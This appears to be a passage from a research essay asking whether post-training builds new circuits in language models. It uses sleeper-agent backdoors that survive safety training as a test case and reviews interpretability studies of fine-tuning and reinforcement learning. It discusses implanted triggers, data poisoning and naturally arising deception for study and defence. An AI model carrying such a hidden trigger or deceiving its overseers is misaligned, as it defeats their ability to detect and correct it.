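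A proper test would first use patching and ablation to locate the trigger detector, the route and the output mechanism in the sleeper agent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) offers a useful starting point, using a form of LoRA in which only a few of the adapter's components are active at once. In some models, the experimenters confined an implanted backdoor to known components so they could check whether their search recovered the right circuit. In adapters spanning several layers, removing the circuit undid the backdoor and left a model close to one that had never had it. Circuits in ordinary LoRA adapters often covered more than half of the adapter, which would make them much harder to follow.

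Researchers could then give such a model safety training and repeat the measurements at regular intervals. If the triggered response stopped, they could patch the detector's original signal into the safety-trained model. If the response returned, the later parts of the path would still work, and the break would be earlier. If it didn't, they could test whether the safety-trained model's own signal still produced the response in the original sleeper agent. If it did, the detector would have survived, and training would have blocked or changed something after it. To learn whether the surviving parts were new, researchers would also need to examine the same components in the model from before the backdoor training.

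## Do backdoors show what ordinary post-training, or the training of stronger models, will build?

The argument from backdoors shows at most that post-training *can* build durable mechanisms with no pretrained counterpart. The claims that post-training usually builds such mechanisms, and that it will build them in stronger models, each need separate evidence.

| Conclusion | Claim | Evidence it needs |
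|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Post-training can build such mechanisms | One model with a mechanism that is both new and durable |
| Typicality | Ordinary post-training usually builds them | Comparisons of models before and after the kinds of training that developers really use |
| Forecast | The training of stronger models will build them | Evidence of how the result changes with a model's ability and with the amount and kind of training |

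The backdoored Llama model that resisted nearly all later training shows that post-training can build something durable, but not that it can build new circuits. Its builders tested only its outputs, so the backdoor may still consist largely of components the model already had. The relevant evidence on what post-training typically builds comes from separate studies that trace circuits before and after fine-tuning unrelated to backdoors.

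### Fine-tuning on skills a model already has

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had compiled those abilities into the weights or taught them with artificial text. In one experiment, they took a network that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the second letter's count always exceeded the first's by a fixed number, say three. The network could therefore get every training example right by counting the first letter and adding three, but this method fails when the difference changes.

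Jain and colleagues call such an added step a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training a little more on the old task, often removed the wrapper and restored the old ability. A wrapper resembles a grade 2 mechanism because a small new piece acts on the output of an old one. Jain and colleagues expect wrappers only where pretraining has supplied a relevant ability, and they used learning rates well below those of pretraining.

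The entity-tracking study from the first section is the best-known case in a real language model. Its main result was that the original 72 heads still produced most of the performance after fine-tuning, but its other results allow a larger role for new components. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent, while the original heads, running alone in the tuned models, reached 72 or 73. They therefore account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the arithmetic-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72.

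In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) examined what such extra heads do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the answer is the name that appeared only once. Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit for this task. It includes name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that can replace them.

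Fine-tuning strengthened the original heads and brought others into the circuit, but the added heads performed functions that the circuit already had. Some backup heads became name movers. The direct contribution of one of these heads to the correct name's logit rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

The added heads contributed less as training went on. After three passes through the data, they supplied 2.2 logits of the circuit's 11.5-logit preference for the right name, or about 19 per cent. After 100 passes, they supplied 0.4 of 26.7 logits, or under 2 per cent. These figures may be too low, because the original heads can partly compensate when researchers remove the added ones.

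Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on corrupted examples, such as ones where the answer was a random name. The model learned the wrong behaviour by weakening or altering the heads that had done the task, rather than by building a new mechanism to suppress them. A few passes through correct examples restored the original circuit.

### Fine-tuning on tasks a model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that GPT-2 already gives the right name about 98 per cent of the time, so fine-tuning has little to build. They instead fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematical tasks at which the models did poorly, such as finding least common multiples.

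They scored every edge, meaning a connection that carries one component's output to a later component, and kept the top 5 per cent as the circuit. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) they counted what had entered or left the circuit:

change rate = average over checkpoints of (number changed since the last checkpoint / number in the first circuit)

On three of the tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. The paper concludes that fine-tuning forms new circuits mostly by changing the connections between components.

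Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a component belongs to the circuit as long as any of its edges does. For example, training could replace 30 of a circuit's 100 edges while keeping the same 20 components.

An edge is also never strictly new, because every component already has access to what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. An edge that "appears" has risen past the cutoff, perhaps from just below it, and displaces another edge that may not have changed.

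Even so, this study is closer to the backdoor case than the earlier studies are, because a model does not respond to an arbitrary trigger before training. One would expect a grade 2 backdoor to have new or much stronger connections between old components.

The circuits that Wang, Hu and colleagues found before fine-tuning reproduced most of the models' behaviour, even though the models were usually wrong then. Finding the same components before and after training therefore doesn't show that they compute the same thing.

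### Whether a newly counted head is newly built

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, scored edges in a similar way in models trained for mathematical reasoning. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written solutions, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

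In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the reasoning circuit. About half joined in the first 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO added relatively few, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

Park and colleagues call these heads emergent, meaning only that they are in the tuned model's circuit and not in the original model's. Fine-tuning doesn't add attention heads. A head can enter the circuit because its score has just passed the cutoff, because it was a backup, or because earlier layers now send it a different input.

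Park and colleagues also used different prompts for each kind of model, tracing its circuit with openings typical of it, such as "To determine the molecular" for an original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model. Some emergent heads may therefore reflect a change of style more than a new way of reasoning.

Ablation gave mixed evidence on whether the emergent heads matter. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, removing them lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one question out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent.

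In the supervised experiment, removing about ten emergent heads had a much larger effect, often reducing scores to close to zero. But removing heads that the smaller model used for trivia questions also reduced its mathematics scores to zero, so such a drop isn't good evidence that the emergent heads specialise in reasoning.

Restoring a head's old weights, as suggested earlier for backdoors, tests more directly whether training changed what the head does. Gupta and colleagues did this for the heads that make a model abandon a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They copied the pretrained model's query and output weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it outputs, into the post-trained model. If post-training had built the behaviour into those weights, the copy should have changed how often the model abandoned right answers, but that rate barely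 moved.

As a control, they copied early layers from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, and this did make it give in more often. The test is limited because the restored heads still received input from the post-trained model's other layers. It shows that the change in behaviour is not in those heads' weights, but it does not show how much post-training built elsewhere.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

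Researchers usually implant backdoors with supervised examples. If supervised fine-tuning alters circuits more than reinforcement learning does, backdoor experiments will tend to overstate how much new circuitry reinforcement learning builds.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report such a difference in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained to answer science questions. The original model's circuit contained 297 attention heads. The new circuit included 52 per cent of them after supervised fine-tuning and 68 per cent after reinforcement learning.

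Chance alone would produce much of these overlaps, because each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads. A random selection of 265 heads, the number in the supervised model's circuit, would include 265/576, or 46 per cent, of the original circuit. For the 296 heads after reinforcement learning, the figure would be 51 per cent. The measured overlaps exceed chance by only 6 and 17 points respectively. Either training reorganised the circuit thoroughly or the search for circuits gives unstable results. Running the search twice on the original model would help to show which.

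The reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so some heads seem to have left the circuit during fine-tuning and returned during reinforcement learning. This suggests that a head can leave a circuit without losing its function.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a cleaner comparison by training supervised and reinforcement learning versions of the same base model on the same data, then using crosscoders to compare their features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features nearly exclusive to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The crosscoders used the standard penalty, which can make features the base model already had look exclusive to the tuned model, so the absolute numbers are doubtful. The contrast between the two methods is more trustworthy because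 the same bias affects both.

Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. Amplifying a small set of features in the base model corrected its answers to between 12.5 and 55.6 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and the test. They conclude that the base model already had the necessary machinery but did not normally activate it.

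However, the base model had answered every one of these questions wrongly, so any disturbance could only improve its score. Random guessing on four-option questions would get about a quarter of them right, and several of the ten results are no higher than that. The larger gains are better evidence for the conclusion.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that even supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning mostly repurposes existing features. Its experiments blocked gradients to keep training from changing particular features. Blocking changes to features that the base and tuned models share eliminated the reasoning ability, while blocking changes to features found only in the base model left it intact.

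Comparisons of weights and connection strengths are harder to interpret. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues found that both methods changed query and key weights the most, but supervised fine-tuning made larger changes overall and altered the middle-layer MLPs more. They froze parts of the model to test whether these changes explained its loss of knowledge, but the results were inconclusive.

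Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning that sampled new answers during training generally strengthened internal connections and made their pattern more varied. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, so they measured changes in how a model does something it could already do.

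Gupta and colleagues followed one known circuit through reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. This stage made hints more influential in 12 of 13 tests. In two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved the influence of hints 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other version's level. Most of the change therefore came from how information reached attention heads that were already in place.

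These studies suggest that ordinary post-training mostly strengthens and reconnects existing components, and that supervised fine-tuning usually changes more than reinforcement learning does. They give little evidence that ordinary post-training regularly builds grade 3 circuits. However, most of the circuit studies focus on attention heads, so they could miss a new computation inside the MLPs.

### How unusual backdoors are

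A model has to store a new association to learn an arbitrary backdoor trigger, whereas post-training on politeness or algebra can draw on what the model learned from a great deal of related text in pretraining. In this respect, backdoors probably overstate how much ordinary post-training adds.

Researchers also supervise the response directly. Each triggered example contains the exact words the model should produce, so the model can learn from the first one. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does from time to time. If a model gives a response with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is

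1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million and N at 10,000, this is about 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning might therefore never find a behaviour that is easy to implant with examples.

Backdoor training is also often narrow and takes little compute, since it uses a small dataset and a LoRA adapter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that model organisms made this way may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained broadly, such as for chat. They could overstate the effects of broad training, because traces of the training topic make narrow training look more distinctive, or understate them, because a short run with a small adapter may build less than a long run would.

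The Anthropic researchers who built probes for sleeper agents similarly caution that their own models provide "little information" about what a model would look like if deception arose in it naturally. They want to identify training environments in which deception might arise without anyone implanting it, and to safely create models with such deception in the laboratory.

None of this refutes the claim that post-training can produce a lasting conditional behaviour. One durable sleeper agent is enough to show that it can, however odd its trigger or artificial its training.

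Sleeper agents show only that training can install a durable conditional behaviour when someone supplies examples of it. This is directly relevant to data poisoning, where an attacker supplies the examples. Deception that arises naturally would need another source, such as a training process that rewards different conduct in different contexts. Backdoor experiments don't test whether ordinary training provides such a source.

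### What longer reinforcement learning might build

A forecast for stronger models depends heavily on what reinforcement learning does, because it is now central to training models for reasoning and coding. Much of the evidence is behavioural. Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the original model catches up with the trained one when k is large, training has probably made existing solutions more frequent, but if the original still fails after a thousand attempts, training may have added something new.

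*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found no sign that reinforcement learning produced new strategies. The researchers taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems in an artificial number system by working forwards, backwards, or in either direction at random. Each direction suits one kind of problem. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, models taught one direction levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent accuracy. Models taught both reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because they had learned when to use each, though their execution also improved.

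In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reached a different result in a setting where they could check every step. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings one rule at a time. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then rewarded it for reaching the right final symbol within a fixed output length. In 40 per cent of the training problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded this length.

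The model began to write valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", which had never appeared as steps in pretraining. These became common from about iteration 5,000 and had overtaken single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps. The models and tasks differ, so the two counts aren't equivalent, but a short run could easily end before such a change begins.

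The original model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but this does not prove that the solutions were absent. Zero successes in 32,768 attempts is still compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 11,000, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. The training problems were also easier, and the original model occasionally solved some problems of that kind. The shortcuts may have begun as rare accidents that reinforcement learning made reliable.

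Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. After training, it found solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on one type of problem that had never required them in training, so the model had not simply memorised answers.

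Conflicting results like these may depend on what the original model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring whether that model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it does both, reinforcement learning can amplify the successes. If it can perform the steps but never combines them, there may be nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments, some small models failed to improve for this reason, even though they could reliably perform every step. A modest amount of supervised practice in combining steps made reinforcement learning effective. If a model can't perform the steps, it probably needs other training first.

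These experiments examined outputs, and the same output can come from different mechanisms. When the grammar model goes from "bae" to "a", it might apply both old rules, one in an earlier layer and the other in a later one. That would be a new connection between old parts. It might instead have learned a direct link from "bae" to "a", which would be closer to a new mechanism.

Activation patching could distinguish a model that applies both rules from one that has stored their combined results. If the model applies both rules, its activations should contain a signal for the intermediate "c", and replacing that signal with the one for another letter should change the answer to the one the second rule gives for that letter. This evidence would improve a forecast, because the two kinds of model can score equally well on one test and behave differently on the next.

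It still wouldn't show what much longer training would build. The circuit studies cover limited training runs, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning was still rearranging the models' features for most of each run. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features most specific to the reinforcement learning model at each checkpoint, and found almost no overlap between the lists from consecutive checkpoints until near the end of training.

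Stronger models may need fewer new circuits because they start with more components that training can reuse. Park and colleagues found that GRPO added many more heads to the circuit of Llama-3.2-1B than to that of the Qwen model, which was already better at mathematics. They suggest that the weaker model needed broader changes, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Longer training on tasks unlike anything in pretraining, however, could require new circuits once a model has achieved all it can by reusing old components.

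Model size alone is a poor guide to what training will build. The durability of backdoors shows no steady trend with size. Gupta and colleagues found no increase in the influence of hints in only one test, which used a 70-billion-parameter model. But reinforcement learning had changed the weights of its 8-billion-parameter counterpart 45 times as much, so the difference may not be due to size. To separate the effect of size from the effect of training, researchers would have to trace the same circuit through increasing amounts of reinforcement learning in models of several sizes.
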